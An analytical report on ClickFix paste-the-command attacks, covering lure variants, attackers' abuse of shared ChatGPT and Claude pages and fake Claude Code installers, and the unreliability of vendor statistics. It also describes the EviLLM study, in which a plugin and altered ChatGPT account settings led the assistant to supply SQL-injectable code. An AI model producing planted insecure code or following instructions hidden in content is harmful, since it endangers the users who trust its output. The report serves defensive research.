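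The user read the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command, which installed a version of AMOS, a Mac infostealer. The malware captured the user's password and gained full control of the machine.

The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) repeated the search and found a ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results, with the genuine web address. The conversation explained how to open Terminal. According to Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025), similar searches produced similar results, which suggests a deliberate campaign. Tech Edition (2025) reported a related case found by the security company Kaspersky, in which adverts on searches for "chatgpt atlas" led to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The attackers had manipulated the conversation so that only installation steps remained visible.

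Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also lets users publish pages. Push Security's *InstallFix* mentions pages on claude.ai that presented malicious commands as Mac utilities and received more than 15,000 views before they were removed.

The address here was genuine, but it only identified the company hosting the page. Anyone with an account could publish there, so the common advice to check a site's address before trusting it offered little protection. Readers might also have thought the instructions were the chatbot's own advice, when an attacker had arranged them. Guardio had seen the same weakness in June 2025, when attackers placed fake Google robot checks on a google.com address.

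In January 2026, a group that Huntress calls KongTuke caused a real browser problem instead of faking one. Huntress' *Dissecting CrashFix* describes a victim who searched for an ad blocker and clicked an advert that led to NexShield, an extension in the official Chrome Web Store. NexShield was almost entirely a copy of uBlock Origin Lite, a legitimate ad blocker. It waited an hour and then opened internal connections in an endless loop until the browser froze.

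When the victim restarted the browser, the extension showed a pop-up saying that the browser had "stopped abnormally" and offering a scan. The scan supposedly found security problems, and the victim was told to open the Run dialog, paste and press Enter. The pop-up displayed what looked like a browser repair command, but the extension had copied a different command to the clipboard. If the victim closed the pop-up but kept the extension, the browser soon froze again, because the attack repeated every ten minutes.

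Microsoft, which investigated the same campaign, thinks the attackers crashed the browser to get more people to run the command. This might well work, because a suspicious person who checked would find that the browser really had failed, and after an hour's delay might not connect the failure with the new extension. However, the attackers first had to get the victim to install the extension, which added a step. They still needed the victim to paste the command because an extension normally can't start other programs on the computer.

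InstallFix, which Push Security reported in March 2026, targeted people who wanted to install Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant. These victims were already looking for a command to paste, so the attackers didn't need to invent a problem for them to fix. The attackers copied the official installation page, including its layout and documentation menu, and changed the address in the installation command. They bought Google adverts for searches such as "Claude Code install". The other links on some of the fake pages led to the real site, so a victim could carry on reading without noticing anything wrong.

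The command installed an infostealer called Amatera. Push Security soon found more fake pages for Claude Code and for NotebookLM, Google's research tool. A month after Push Security's first report, Expel's *InstallFix* described fake Claude Code pages as common. Techzine observed that the attackers did not have to invent a reason for users to run the command.

InstallFix also shows a limit of the usual advice never to run commands from a website. That advice would have protected a Claude Code user from the fake page, but it also rules out following the official instructions. Push Security lists Homebrew, Rust and Bun among the many other developer tools with one-line installers. Checking the address in the command is safer, but a newcomer may not know the correct address.

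### Longer commands and other places to paste

Some later campaigns had people paste the command somewhere other than the Run dialog, which cuts off anything beyond roughly 260 characters. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes attackers who sent people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, where longer scripts of several lines are more likely to work. Attackers used this approach before it was called TerminalFix. TA571's first lure used a PowerShell window in March 2024, and Cybersecurity Help's *ClickFix campaign abusing Windows Terminal to deploy Lumma Stealer* covers a campaign that was using Windows Terminal by March 2026.

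The TerminalFix lure imitated the checks that Cloudflare runs to protect many websites. Using a terminal also let the attackers continue the deception after the victim pasted the command. The command cleared the window, printed "Starting Cloudflare verification", and ended with a green message confirming that the visitor was not a robot. The Run dialog closes when the user presses Enter, so a lure that uses it has to open another window to show similar messages.

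These messages hid the fact that the command was installing malware, which examined the victim's company network and looked for important machines such as database and backup servers. The malware then set up a tunnel that let the attackers reach other computers on the network. Microsoft warns that attackers with this kind of access typically go on to steal data and install ransomware, but it didn't observe either in this campaign.

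Other attackers kept using the Run dialog but shortened the command. The Hacker News' *ClickFix Smuggles Payloads Through Browser Cache to Bypass Windows Run Limits* (2026) reports a method that Microsoft had observed by October 2026. Browsers store images and other files in a cache so that pages load faster. A hacked website placed a script there, disguised as an image, before showing the visitor any instructions. The pasted command then only had to find the file and run it.

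MITRE advises defenders to watch for a download passed straight to a shell, but in this attack the browser had already fetched the script, as it would any picture. The cached script still downloaded more malware from a server afterwards.

Some variants have the victim paste text somewhere other than a terminal or the Run dialog. In FileFix, the page opens a File Explorer window and asks the visitor to paste what looks like a document's location into the address bar, which also runs commands. In ConsentFix, which Push Security uncovered in 2025, the victim pastes a web address instead of a command. The victim signs in on a genuine Microsoft page, lands on an address that contains a login code, and pastes that address into the attacker's page. The attacker then uses the code to get into the account. Security software on the victim's computer has nothing to find because nothing malicious has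 run there. As in other ClickFix attacks, a page persuades the victim to copy text they don't understand.

In the most recent cases, ClickFix often provides initial access, an attacker's first entry into a machine or network. Infostealers remain common, and Microsoft's *ACR Stealer* (2026) describes two campaigns from the summer that both began with a pasted command but installed the same malware in different ways. But The Hacker News' *ROMULUS ClickFix Attacks Deliver RAT That Can Spy on Users* (2026), from November, describes a program for watching and controlling the victim's computer. Red Code's *How Attackers Are Adapting ClickFix Into Longer Attack Chains* (2026), from 4 December, links recent campaigns to attackers spreading through a company's network and taking control of it. In one case, the victim searched Bing for Westlaw, a legal research service, and clicked an advert that led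 to a fake Westlaw page.

*Fake PharmaCare PDF sent from genuine provider accounts delivers remote-access malware* describes a lure that was harder to recognise because it came from the real email address of each company's own benefits provider. The email linked to a supposed PDF, and a fake verification step then led Windows users to install the malware. Checking the sender would not have protected them, just as checking the address did not protect people from the shared ChatGPT conversations.

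### Lures that failed

Investigators can establish how a lure works with some confidence because they can run its command on an isolated machine and record each stage. Huntress and Microsoft both described the same extension, delayed crash and remote-control program in CrashFix. Investigators can also learn from the code what the attackers wanted. KongTuke's script checked whether the computer belonged to a company network, and only company computers received the finished malware. Home computers went through a different series of downloads, and at the end of it the attackers' server returned "TEST PAYLOAD!!!!" to Huntress.

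Other lures also did not always lead to an infection. For several days in May 2024, the hacked sites for which Proofpoint coined the name ClickFix kept showing their fake error after the address in the command had gone offline, so visitors who followed every step were not infected. One of TA427's attacks stopped after setting up two scheduled tasks, one of which was meant to run a file that did not exist. Some of the Odyssey pages gave Windows users a harmless command, apparently because the attackers were only interested in Macs. Even an accurate count of the people who ran a pasted command would therefore be higher than the number of infections.

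These failures are on record because researchers found the pages and tested them. A person who becomes suspicious of a fake robot check and closes the tab usually leaves nothing for an investigator to find. TA571 sent over 100,000 emails and the malicious Claude pages had over 15,000 views, but neither report gives the number of people who ran the command. Proofpoint says the GitHub campaign "impacted" at least 300 organisations, which could mean that they received the emails or that someone there followed the instructions. None of these figures can be used to calculate a success rate.

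Case reports can also mistake an authorised test for a real attack. In October 2025 the security company Expel documented a ClickFix attack that hid its payload in the browser cache. According to The Hacker News, the attack was an authorised exercise by the French security company Intrinsec. The technique did work, however, and a year later Microsoft found it in real attacks.

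## Counts of attacks and of victims

A ClickFix lure can appear on thousands of websites even if nearly everyone ignores it, because showing it to one more visitor costs the attacker almost nothing. The best-known figures measure how common ClickFix is, not how often it works. They come from security companies, each counting what its own products or researchers recorded.

### ESET's detections

The most quoted percentage comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2025), whose *Threat Report* said that ClickFix detections had risen by 517% in six months and made up 8% of the attacks the company blocked. That is a little over six times as many detections as in the previous half-year. ESET's press release gives the period as December 2024 to May 2025.

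ESET records a detection when one of its products recognises part of an attack, in this case the fake check, which the company calls HTML/FakeCaptcha. A person whose software blocks the page probably never reads the instructions, so most of these detections should represent people who were protected. SC Media's *ClickFix intrusions skyrocket, report finds* described the same number as a 517% rise in "intrusions", which implies that the attacks succeeded.

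HTML/FakeCaptcha then "nearly vanished" from ESET's data in the second half of 2025, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*. ESET (2026) reports in its *Threat Report H1 2026* that detections from December 2025 to May 2026 were 108% higher than in the previous half-year, when they were very low. ESET adds that they were still below the level of early 2025, so a year-on-year comparison would show a fall.

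People who quote the two percentage rises together tend to omit the fall between them. The security company CTM360, writing in The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026), describes a 517% rise and then "a further 108%". According to ESET, ClickFix's total growth since late 2024 was less than the initial sixfold rise, not the nearly thirteenfold growth that multiplying the two figures would give.

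It's unclear whether the technique itself almost disappeared in late 2025. ESET had helped law enforcement disrupt Lumma that spring, and fake checks were one of Lumma's main routes to victims, so some of the fall in detections was probably real. But Unit 42 found a ClickFix kit in active use from July to October 2025. Attackers may also have changed their pages enough that ESET's products classified them under another name or missed them. ESET says the true prevalence is probably higher than the HTML/FakeCaptcha count because dozens of other detections cover the pasted commands, scripts and payloads.

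The count also depends on who buys ESET's software. In the first half of 2026, Japan had 14% of the detections. Slovakia, where ESET has its head office, had 7%, more than France, Spain or Peru, although it has fewer than six million people.

### Microsoft's notifications

The claim that ClickFix is the most common way into a company comes from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*. The report attributes 47% of attacks to ClickFix, 35% to phishing, 10% to password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), 7% to malicious or manipulated websites and search results, and 1% to software vulnerabilities.

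These percentages are shares of the notifications sent by Defender Experts, a Microsoft service whose analysts search customers' security data for attacks and notify the customers. The 47% is therefore a share of the attacks on those customers that the analysts noticed and thought worth reporting. It doesn't measure how often ClickFix attacks succeed or what share of companies were attacked. Microsoft doesn't give the number of notifications.

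Another chart in the same report shows very different results. It covers cases handled by Microsoft's incident response team, which organisations call in after a serious break-in. In 20% of those cases, the team could not identify how the attacker got in. Attacks on public-facing applications and the use of valid accounts each made up 11%. The chart does not list ClickFix separately, but the four categories most likely to include it (social engineering, phishing, drive-by compromise and content injection) total 23%.

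Both charts can be right. An analyst may send a notification soon after a suspicious command runs, and the customer may clean up the one infected laptop without needing the incident response team. A break-in through an unpatched server may go unnoticed until the damage is serious. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks* (2026) repeats the 47% and quotes a third source, Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which ranks the exploitation of vulnerabilities first at 31%. Exploitation of vulnerabilities therefore makes up 1%, 11% or 31% of the total, depending on whose cases are counted.

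The categories also overlap. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes a campaign that sent phishing emails with a ZIP file attached. The file led to a fake Portuguese tax authority site with a ClickFix lure meant to install Lampion, an infostealer that focuses on banking information. An analyst could reasonably classify this attack as phishing or ClickFix. The shares in the Defender Experts chart add up to exactly 100%, so each attack seems to have been counted in only one category, and a different classification rule would have changed the 47%.

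### Addresses, websites and rankings

CTM360 itself counted web addresses. It found more than 17,000 infected addresses in a single campaign, all serving fake Cloudflare checks, and about 3,000 were still serving them when it wrote in September 2026. Each address identifies a page, and a hacked online shop may have hundreds of pages. TechRadar's *Thousands of web pages abused by hackers to spread malware* mixes up pages and sites, giving a Google count of 14,000 hacked WordPress sites as "web pages" in the headline and "websites" in the article.

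Counts of websites also vary widely between security vendors. Rapid7 identified more than 250 infected sites in a campaign it was following, while Lumu put the number in a campaign at over 260,000. These may have been different campaigns, and a company that scans more of the web will find more sites.

The attackers also decide who sees the lure, so counts made by visiting pages can miss infected ones. In the campaign CTM360 studied, the page sent each visitor's operating system and version to the attackers' server, which replied with instructions on whom to target. The page showed the lure to Windows users but not to phone users, and a cookie then hid it from repeat visitors for 90 days. A scanner that looked like a phone, or returned with the same cookie during that time, would have recorded an infected page as clean.

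Counting the servers behind the lure gives yet another total. The hacked sites looked up the current server in a record on the Polygon blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. On one day of CTM360's analysis, the record pointed to three different servers in turn. A server count would have made the campaign look three times as large that day, although nobody had changed the hacked sites.

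None of this gives the number of victims. Dataconomy reported that about 200,000 unique users were "potentially exposed" to ClearFake, which means at most that they reached a page where the lure might appear. *ClickFix campaign in Ukraine compromises over 100 websites to spread Lunex malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that Ukraine's computer emergency team counted the hacked sites but did not say how many computers were infected.

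The cloud security company Netskope publishes a ranking instead of a total. On 30 October 2026, its entry on ClickFix ranked it as the number one threat worldwide over the previous four weeks. ClickFix was first in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and North America, and second in the Middle East and Oceania. It was also down 31% from the four weeks before that. A threat can stay in first place while declining if it had a large lead or if other threats decline too. Four weeks is too short to distinguish a lasting fall from a pause between campaigns.

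ClickFix's first place depends partly on how broad the label is. Netskope lists it in its malware library beside individual programs such as Lumma and Amatera, but ClickFix is a technique that many groups use to deliver many programs. The entry covers 515 different alert names. If Netskope split these by kit or criminal group, perhaps none of the resulting entries would rank first.

### One lure in several counts

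These figures cannot be added together. Suppose, for example, that three people visit the same hacked website. The first has an ESET product, which blocks the page. The second works for a company that uses Defender Experts and runs the command, which triggers a notification. The third runs the command on a home computer with only its built-in security software and has a set of passwords stolen.

ESET records one detection and no infection. Microsoft records one notification, which probably corresponds to a person who ran the command. The third visitor was infected but may not appear in anyone's figures. CTM360 might count 200 infected addresses on the site, whether or not anybody visited them. Adding the detection, the notification and the addresses gives 202, but these are different kinds of things, so the total doesn't measure attacks or victims.

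Dividing one count by another, such as notifications by detections, would not give a success rate, because the two counts mostly cover different people. Some people would also be counted twice, since a company may run products from several vendors that each record the same attack.

Each series could be a fair guide to its own trend if the company keeps its method and customers roughly constant. Even then, a new detection rule can raise the count overnight without any change in what attackers do. The third visitor is the hardest to include. Report URI, a company that monitors what runs on its customers' web pages, points out that a ClickFix attack leaves little of the usual evidence, such as a downloaded file with a bad reputation or a blocked script.

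### The ErrTraffic dashboard

Attackers are better placed to count victims because they control the page that people see and the server that the pasted command contacts, and can record activity on both. Some plainly do this. Netskope lists a network signature for a ClickFix server's reply that reads "Click Logged Successfully".

One such record is the dashboard of ErrTraffic, a kit that a seller called LenAI advertised on Russian-language crime forums in December 2025 for $800. The kit scrambles the text of a hacked website so that the page looks broken, then offers a button to repair it. Hudson Rock's *The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* (2025) reproduced the dashboard, which showed 34 views, 20 downloads and a conversion rate of 58.8%.

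The rate is very uncertain because there were so few views. If those 34 were a random sample of visitors, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 74%. But the sample probably wasn't random. Hudson Rock thought the low traffic pointed to a test campaign, in which case some of the clicks may have come from the seller or a customer trying out the button, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility.

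The shares of operating systems on the same dashboard are odd too. Windows has 69% and Android 36%, which makes 105%.

Hudson Rock defines a "download" in its table as a user who clicked the "Fix" button, but in its summary it refers to "successful infection rates" among visitors who interacted with the lure. A click and an infection are different events, and the denominators also differ, because 34 is the number of views rather than the number of visitors who interacted.

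The security company Censys later obtained the kit's source code from a badly configured server. According to Censys' *ErrTraffic*, the kit could show a fake browser update, a fake missing-font notice or, in version 3 only, a ClickFix lure. In the first two modes, clicking the button downloads a file that the visitor still has to open. The ClickFix mode instead gives the visitor a command to paste, so a download in that mode shows that somebody ran the command.

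The dashboard showing the 58.8% conversion rate was from version 2. Hudson Rock says that version copied a PowerShell command to the clipboard, which conflicts with Censys's account, but Censys had the code. If Censys is right, the best-known conversion rate for ClickFix comes from a test in which nobody was asked to paste anything. At least some of the Android visitors could not have run a PowerShell command anyway.

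Hudson Rock's conclusion still warned of conversion rates approaching 60%, and Censys repeated the phrase in the introduction to its analysis of the ErrTraffic kit. LevelBlue's *Err Hiding and Seek* links a later version of the kit, version 3, first advertised in January 2026, to real campaigns with fake crash screens and robot checks. A dashboard from one of those campaigns would be much better evidence than the first one, but none appears to be public.

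### A kit that waits for the download

Helme (2026), in *Inside a ClickFix Malware Kit*, examined a kit from November 2026 that comes much closer to counting the right thing. The kit showed a fake Cloudflare check at an address one letter away from Fox News's. The kit's author had left comments in the code, in Russian, for whoever was setting it up. Helme named it the Build Card kit, after a term in the comments.

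Each time the page loads, it generates a random visitor number and includes it in the command it copies to the clipboard. When someone runs the command, their computer requests an installer from the attackers' server, and the request includes the visitor number. The server then marks that visitor as done. The page checks the server every 2.5 seconds and shows "Waiting..." until the visitor is marked as done. It then shows "Verification successful" and sends the visitor to a real Fox News article.

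The author explains in the comments why the test is so strict. Earlier, the page had treated other events as signs of success, including the browser window losing focus. The window loses focus when the Run dialog opens, but also when a person switches to another window. The kit had therefore recorded successes for people who had only switched windows. It then removed the fake check and let them through, so they never ran the command.

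This evidence is useful because the author had no reason to understate the results. Criminals relied on misleading signals of their own, and they found out because they were losing victims as a result. Any dashboard that counts clicks, pastes or window changes as conversions could overcount in the same way.

The stricter signal still counts downloads of the installer, which may differ from the number of victims. Security software might delete the installer before it runs, and the count would include a researcher testing the command on an isolated machine. A person who reloads the page gets a new number, so page loads don't exactly match the number of viewers. Even so, dividing confirmed downloads by page loads would give a reasonable estimate of the share of viewers who ran the command. The operators could calculate this, but there appears to be no published figure.

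### How a low rate can pay

A cheap attack can make money even if very few people fall for it, so ClickFix may have spread among criminals without working well, although Proofpoint took its spread as a sign that it does. **Every number in this example is invented.** An attacker spends $3,000 on a kit and traffic from hacked websites, and 100,000 people see the lure.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of everyone who saw the lure |
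|---|---|---|---|
| See the lure | 100,000 | | 100% |
| Click the fake check | 2,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Paste and run the command | 200 | 10% | 0.2% |
| End up infected | 100 | 50% | 0.1% |

If the data from an infected computer is worth $100 on average, the attacker takes in $10,000 and keeps $7,000, even though only 0.2% of the people who saw the lure ran the command.

The break-even point is lower still. The attacker needs 30 infections to recover $3,000. Half of the commands fail, so 60 people have to run one, which is 0.06% of viewers. In general:

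share of viewers who must run the command = cost ÷ (viewers × share of commands that work × value of an infection)

More viewers or a higher value per infection would lower that share. The value of each infection can also vary widely around the average. In this example, the $10,000 might come from 99 computers worth $10 each and one whose owner had $9,010 in a cryptocurrency wallet. Hudson Rock describes another way attackers save money. Infostealers also collect the logins of people who run websites, and criminals can use those logins to put the lure on more sites, so some of their later traffic comes through earlier victims' sites.

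The table also gives several "conversion rates" for the same campaign. The attacker could truthfully advertise 2%, 10% or 50%, or the 0.2% of viewers who ran the command. A rate is close to meaningless unless the two stages it compares are stated, and a seller will naturally prefer to quote the largest.

The example cannot show that the true rate is low, because an attack that had the same costs but fooled 5% of viewers would earn much more.

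### No sound measurement so far

There appears to be no sound public measurement of what share of people who see a real ClickFix lure run the command. Measuring this would require counting the different people who saw the lure in a sufficiently large campaign, and how many of them ran the command, with automated scanners and researchers excluded from both counts.

Most of the security companies' counts leave out both the number of people who saw the lure and the number who ran the command, and the rest leave out one of them. The ErrTraffic dashboard counts views, but the other event it counts is not running the command, and it recorded far too few of either. Cao and colleagues' Facebook experiment counted the people who ran the script but not those who saw it. Staged tests can supply both numbers, but only for people facing a researcher's lure in the researcher's setting.

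The records of a real campaign may yet become public. CyberInsider reports that the attackers behind StopAndProtect, a ClickFix campaign studied by the security company Check Point, stored screenshots, logs and reports from infected computers on hacked WordPress sites, and left one directory open for researchers to browse. Researchers could use reports from infected computers to count victims. Calculating an infection rate would also require the attackers' record of everyone who saw the fake check and did nothing.

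## Studies of people who copy and run commands

No published experiment or workplace simulation appears to have recorded who pastes the command when shown a ClickFix page. Security companies offer many explanations for why people comply, but the evidence on these explanations comes from studies of other tasks, such as copying code from a chatbot, giving a website access to files or opening test emails at work.

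Two companies already sell tests that could supply the missing number. Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes five ClickFix templates that employers can send to staff. The software logs who clicks the link and who then presses the copy button, but not who pastes, though the company says it is testing ways to measure that step. Arsen, which sells similar simulations, says employees who know what ClickFix looks like are "far less likely to fall for it". Neither company gives results. Copy-button figures could also overstate how many people would run the command, since some will press the button and then stop when the page asks them to open the Run dialog.

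### A copy button that copied different code

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to pastejacking. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the researchers asked volunteers to write two short Python programs with ChatGPT's help, one to store website comments in a database and the other to encrypt and decrypt text. Participants pasted their finished code into a web form.

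Thirteen of them used a Chrome browser with a plugin built by the researchers. The plugin sent each request to ChatGPT and to a second AI model instructed to write code with a security weakness. Participants saw ChatGPT's real answer, but when they pressed "copy code", the plugin put the second model's version on the clipboard. The altered comment program, for example, was open to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a comment box and the program runs them.

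Ten of the 13 submitted both altered programs. With so few people, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 50% to 92%.

Of the other three participants, one typed every line by hand and never used the copy button. Another submitted clean code, which the researchers attributed to a shortcoming in the plugin. The third noticed that the pasted text was odd and submitted clean code, but thought the clipboard still held the previous participant's text. At most about 11 people therefore received swapped code and could have caught it, and none of the 13 reported that the copy button was changing what they copied.

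Eight more volunteers faced an attack that did not swap the copied text. The researchers added instructions to the settings of the ChatGPT account, so ChatGPT itself wrote and displayed the weak code. Seven of the eight submitted both weak programs. Comparing the pasted text with the screen would not have helped them, because the two matched. The results for the two groups are so similar that hiding the weak code may have added little to the attack's success.

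Across both groups, only two of the 21 participants reported anything odd. One was the person who thought it was a leftover paste. The other noticed that Chrome had marked the ChatGPT site as not secure, but submitted the altered code anyway.

The results of an earlier pilot were less one-sided. Ryu and colleagues left out its 22 participants, who had tested a first version of the plugin. Only five of them submitted any altered code, and the researchers class four others as resilient. One of those four became suspicious after seeing the "not secure" label, and used a text-comparison website to confirm that the copy button produced different code from what they had selected by hand. Another reported that the button had copied "different and insecure code". The researchers blame the plugin's design for most of the other clean submissions, so leaving out the pilot is defensible. But it also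 removed the people who had caught the swap, and the main result applies only to a plugin that the researchers had improved after hearing from them.

The experiment probably overstates how easily an attacker could slip in a terminal command. Both versions of the code were working Python programs, and telling them apart could require spotting one wrong punctuation mark. A PowerShell command in place of an expected line of Python would look much stranger. The participants also had nothing of their own at risk, since they were submitting code for a study and not putting it on a live website.

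### Giving a website access to a folder

ClickFix victims carry out a series of steps on their own computers because a website asks them to. Somé and Durumeric (2025), in *User Profiles*, tested whether people would follow such steps when doing so put their files at risk. They recruited paid participants online for what looked like an ordinary questionnaire, and analysed the 38 who finished it with valid answers. Each person downloaded the questionnaire, filled it in, saved the answers as a PDF and sent it back.

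Participants could send the answers by selecting the single PDF in the usual upload window or by giving the website access to the folder that held it. The second option used the File System Access API, a feature of Chrome and related browsers that lets a website read and change files once the user agrees.

Folder access becomes dangerous if the user has also unpacked a ZIP archive from the same site. The archive can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. On a Mac or Linux computer, an attacker's link could point to the top of the disk, so giving the website access to the unpacked folder would give it access to everything on the disk. The researchers left out the link and counted how many people took the steps that would have made it work.

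Thirty-four people downloaded the ZIP, 23 gave folder access, and 19 did both, which is half of the participants (95% interval about 35% to 65%). Nearly everyone downloaded the ZIP, so the result depends mostly on how people chose to upload. About 70% of those who gave folder access dragged the folder onto the page, which may have felt like any other upload.

Most participants said they had found nothing suspicious. One wrote, "I didn't even think of security." Somé and Durumeric conclude that people were unaware of the danger, and the answers support this. It is less clear that the participants judged badly, because they had read a consent form that described what they would do, they were taking part through an established research platform, and the website was harmless. Anyone who found the steps too strange could leave, and would not be counted among the 38. Nobody in the study ran a command,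 so the 50% does not estimate how many people would paste one.

### Phishing tests as a rough scale

Much larger samples are available for simulated phishing, in which employers send staff harmless imitations of scam emails. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* covers 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. According to THE Journal's *Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password.

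Proofpoint, another large vendor, reports similar figures. Its *Data from 2024 Phishing Tests Reveals How Human-Targeted Threats Are Evolving*, based on 212 million messages, gives an average failure rate of 4.93%, and 2.46% for tests that asked people to enter data. Yet the hardest of its lures fooled 40.37% of recipients. In a trial at a large healthcare organisation, Ho, Mirian and colleagues also found failure rates from 1% or 2% for some lures to about 30% for others. Since results vary this much between emails in the same workplace, ClickFix probably has no single success rate either.

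The rates also depend on who is tested and what counts as failing. *Research Finds Training Can Produce Huge Reductions in Phishing Success* reports that, according to the security training vendor KnowBe4, 33.1% of employees interact with a simulated phishing email before receiving its recommended training. This is six times Fortra's click rate.

These numbers could be too high or too low for ClickFix. Opening a terminal and pasting a command takes more effort than clicking a link, so fewer people should do it. But a visitor who meets a fake robot check usually wants the page behind it, while most employees did not ask for the email that tested them, so visitors may be more willing to comply. The simulations make it plausible that a few people in a hundred would follow at least some of the steps in an ordinary lure, but they don't give a more precise figure for pasting.

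### Why people comply

Habit is probably the most common explanation for why people run the commands. Elastic's *A Wretch Client* calls it "verification fatigue", meaning that people have clicked through so many security checks that they no longer read what a new one asks. UT Austin's *"Prove you're human" just became the attack* (2026) describes clicking through such a check as a ritual that almost nobody questions. Neither tested this explanation. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 people who met Google's robot checks while creating a university account or recovering a password. They got better at the checkbox version with practice and considered it easy.

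That fits the habit explanation, but only for the first click. People aren't used to pressing Windows+R to prove they are human, so something else must lead them to complete that step. The first ClickFix lures were also error messages with no robot check. Habit may help explain why attackers moved to fake checks, but the attack doesn't require it.

Microsoft points to people's tendency to solve minor technical problems themselves. Luntama (2026), in *What Is a ClickFix Attack?*, adds that the attack works particularly well where employers expect staff to solve problems quickly and on their own. This explanation fits the early error messages and the browser that really crashed, but not the two experiments, where nothing was broken and the risky step was part of a task participants were trying to finish. A wish to finish the task at hand would explain both the experiments and the lures, including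 the fake installation pages, whose visitors had no fault to repair, but it is so broad that it would be hard to disprove.

Trust in the site or sender has somewhat better support. TechSpot's *Hackers found a way to weaponize CAPTCHA pages, and it's incredibly effective* describes a hotel campaign in which attackers took over real Booking.com and hotel accounts and wrote to guests with their actual reservation details. The article says this credibility was decisive, but that is an inference from the cases that worked, with no comparison group of guests who got the same lure from a stranger. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) asked twelve participants to look at screenshots or listen to recordings of several kinds of scam, then say whether they would go along and why. Messages that relied on authority persuaded them only 13.3% of the time. Those who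 refused often said that the request had come through the wrong channel or that the design looked illegitimate, and "seems legitimate" was a common reason for accepting.

People appear to check whether a request fits its apparent source. The study had twelve participants and the scams had no real consequences for them, so it can't show how much this checking matters in practice. But it would explain why attackers hijack hotel accounts and copy Cloudflare's pages. It would also mean that many victims do check requests, and that attackers have learned what they look for.

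Most people cannot read PowerShell, and almost no one can read scrambled text, but studies cast doubt on whether being able to read code gives much protection. Ryu and colleagues describe their participants as mostly graduate students with formal security training. Those with more programming expertise missed only slightly fewer weaknesses, a difference well within chance. In Cao and colleagues' survey about pasting scripts into the address bar, the people who said they could program were the most willing to do it.

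In the EviLLM study, participants who had thought before about chatbots supplying malicious code tended to make fewer mistakes. Thirteen of the 21 participants said they had rarely or never thought about it. The correlation was moderate (−0.44) and statistically significant, but it was one of nine that the researchers calculated, and with only 21 people one such result could easily be luck. The pilot participant who caught the swap with a comparison website fits the same pattern, having suspected the page before checking the code.

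The last explanation, put forward by Beauceron Security, is that security courses teach people about links and attachments but not pasted commands. Some data from the training company Hoxhunt supports this. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) describes tests that used fake calendar invitations, a format most staff had not practised on. The failure rate reached 24%, four to six times the usual level. Hoxhunt gives 20% as the normal rate before its training starts, so trained staff did about as badly on the new format as untrained staff usually do. Lack of practice may not be the only reason, though, because many email programs add invitations to the calendar automatically and then remind the user to open them.

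The argument also assumes that training works on the threats it covers. Ho and colleagues ran the strongest test of this, a randomised experiment that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference to whether employees failed the simulations, and training given as part of the exercises reduced failures by only about 2%. If training barely changes how people respond to phishing links, then leaving pasted commands out of it cannot explain much of why people run them.

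Other studies are more favourable to training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed over 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and found that continuous training halved successful attacks within six months. KnowBe4 claims a fall of 86% after twelve months. However, comparing the same workforce before and after training cannot separate the effect of training from other changes, such as careless employees leaving or staff learning to recognise the tests. Random assignment solves this problem. Frequent practice may still work better than the occasional lessons in the hospital trial.

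Training against ClickFix may be easier than training against phishing because the rule is simple. Luntama states it as "Websites do not require system commands to verify access." An employee only has to notice that a robot check has asked them to open the Run dialog, rather than judge whether an email looks genuine. This is a good reason to expect better results, but nobody seems to have published any. The rule covers only fake checks, not fake installation pages.

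### How a reason to paste becomes permission

We can learn something from ClickFix about following instructions found in content even if none of these explanations is the main one. The argument for this depends on what happens to a command between the page and the shell.

A pasted command doesn't show where it was copied from, which is a problem for investigators as well as for the person pasting it. Rapid7, which studied a ClickFix attack that used a fake Claude installer, recommends monitoring Windows' list of recent Run dialog entries. Because that list records the command but not the page it came from, Rapid7 also recommends checking the user's browsing history for the source.

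The computer treats a command with no recorded source as the user's own. The user presses Enter and the command runs with that user's permissions, so MITRE files the technique under "User Execution". Security software can still flag what the command does next, but Luntama notes that starting PowerShell is not suspicious in itself because administrators use it every day.

The person agrees to the purpose stated on the page, which can differ from what the command does. Suppose a page says that pasting a line will prove the visitor is human, and the line is `echo hello`. The visitor agrees to prove that they are human, but the command only prints "hello". Nothing on the computer checks the command against the stated purpose, because the shell receives only the command. NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), from the Swiss government's cybersecurity centre, describes victims as "effectively authorising the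 infection of their own systems". That is accurate about the permission the computer receives, but not about what the victim intended. In the folder study, people similarly agreed to send one PDF but gave a website the right to change a whole folder.

Legitimate installation guides also include commands for readers to copy and run, and readers usually trust the page's description of what a command will do. People therefore can't protect themselves by refusing every request to run a copied command without also refusing legitimate ones.

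Whoever writes the instructions can therefore use the reader's access to the computer by giving them a believable reason to run a command. A victim may have judged sensibly whether the request looked normal, without knowing what the command would download or from whom.

### Exposure or gullibility

The spread of ClickFix is poor evidence that most people will run whatever a page tells them to. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) calls ClickFix a "high-ROI" template, meaning that it earns attackers a lot for what they spend, but a cheap lure can do that even if very few viewers run the command. If so, the number of infections reflects how many people saw the page, and most of them were not fooled.

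Because of this objection, the number of attacks or victims can't support a claim about people in general. Case reports also call for caution, because they start with someone who pasted the command.

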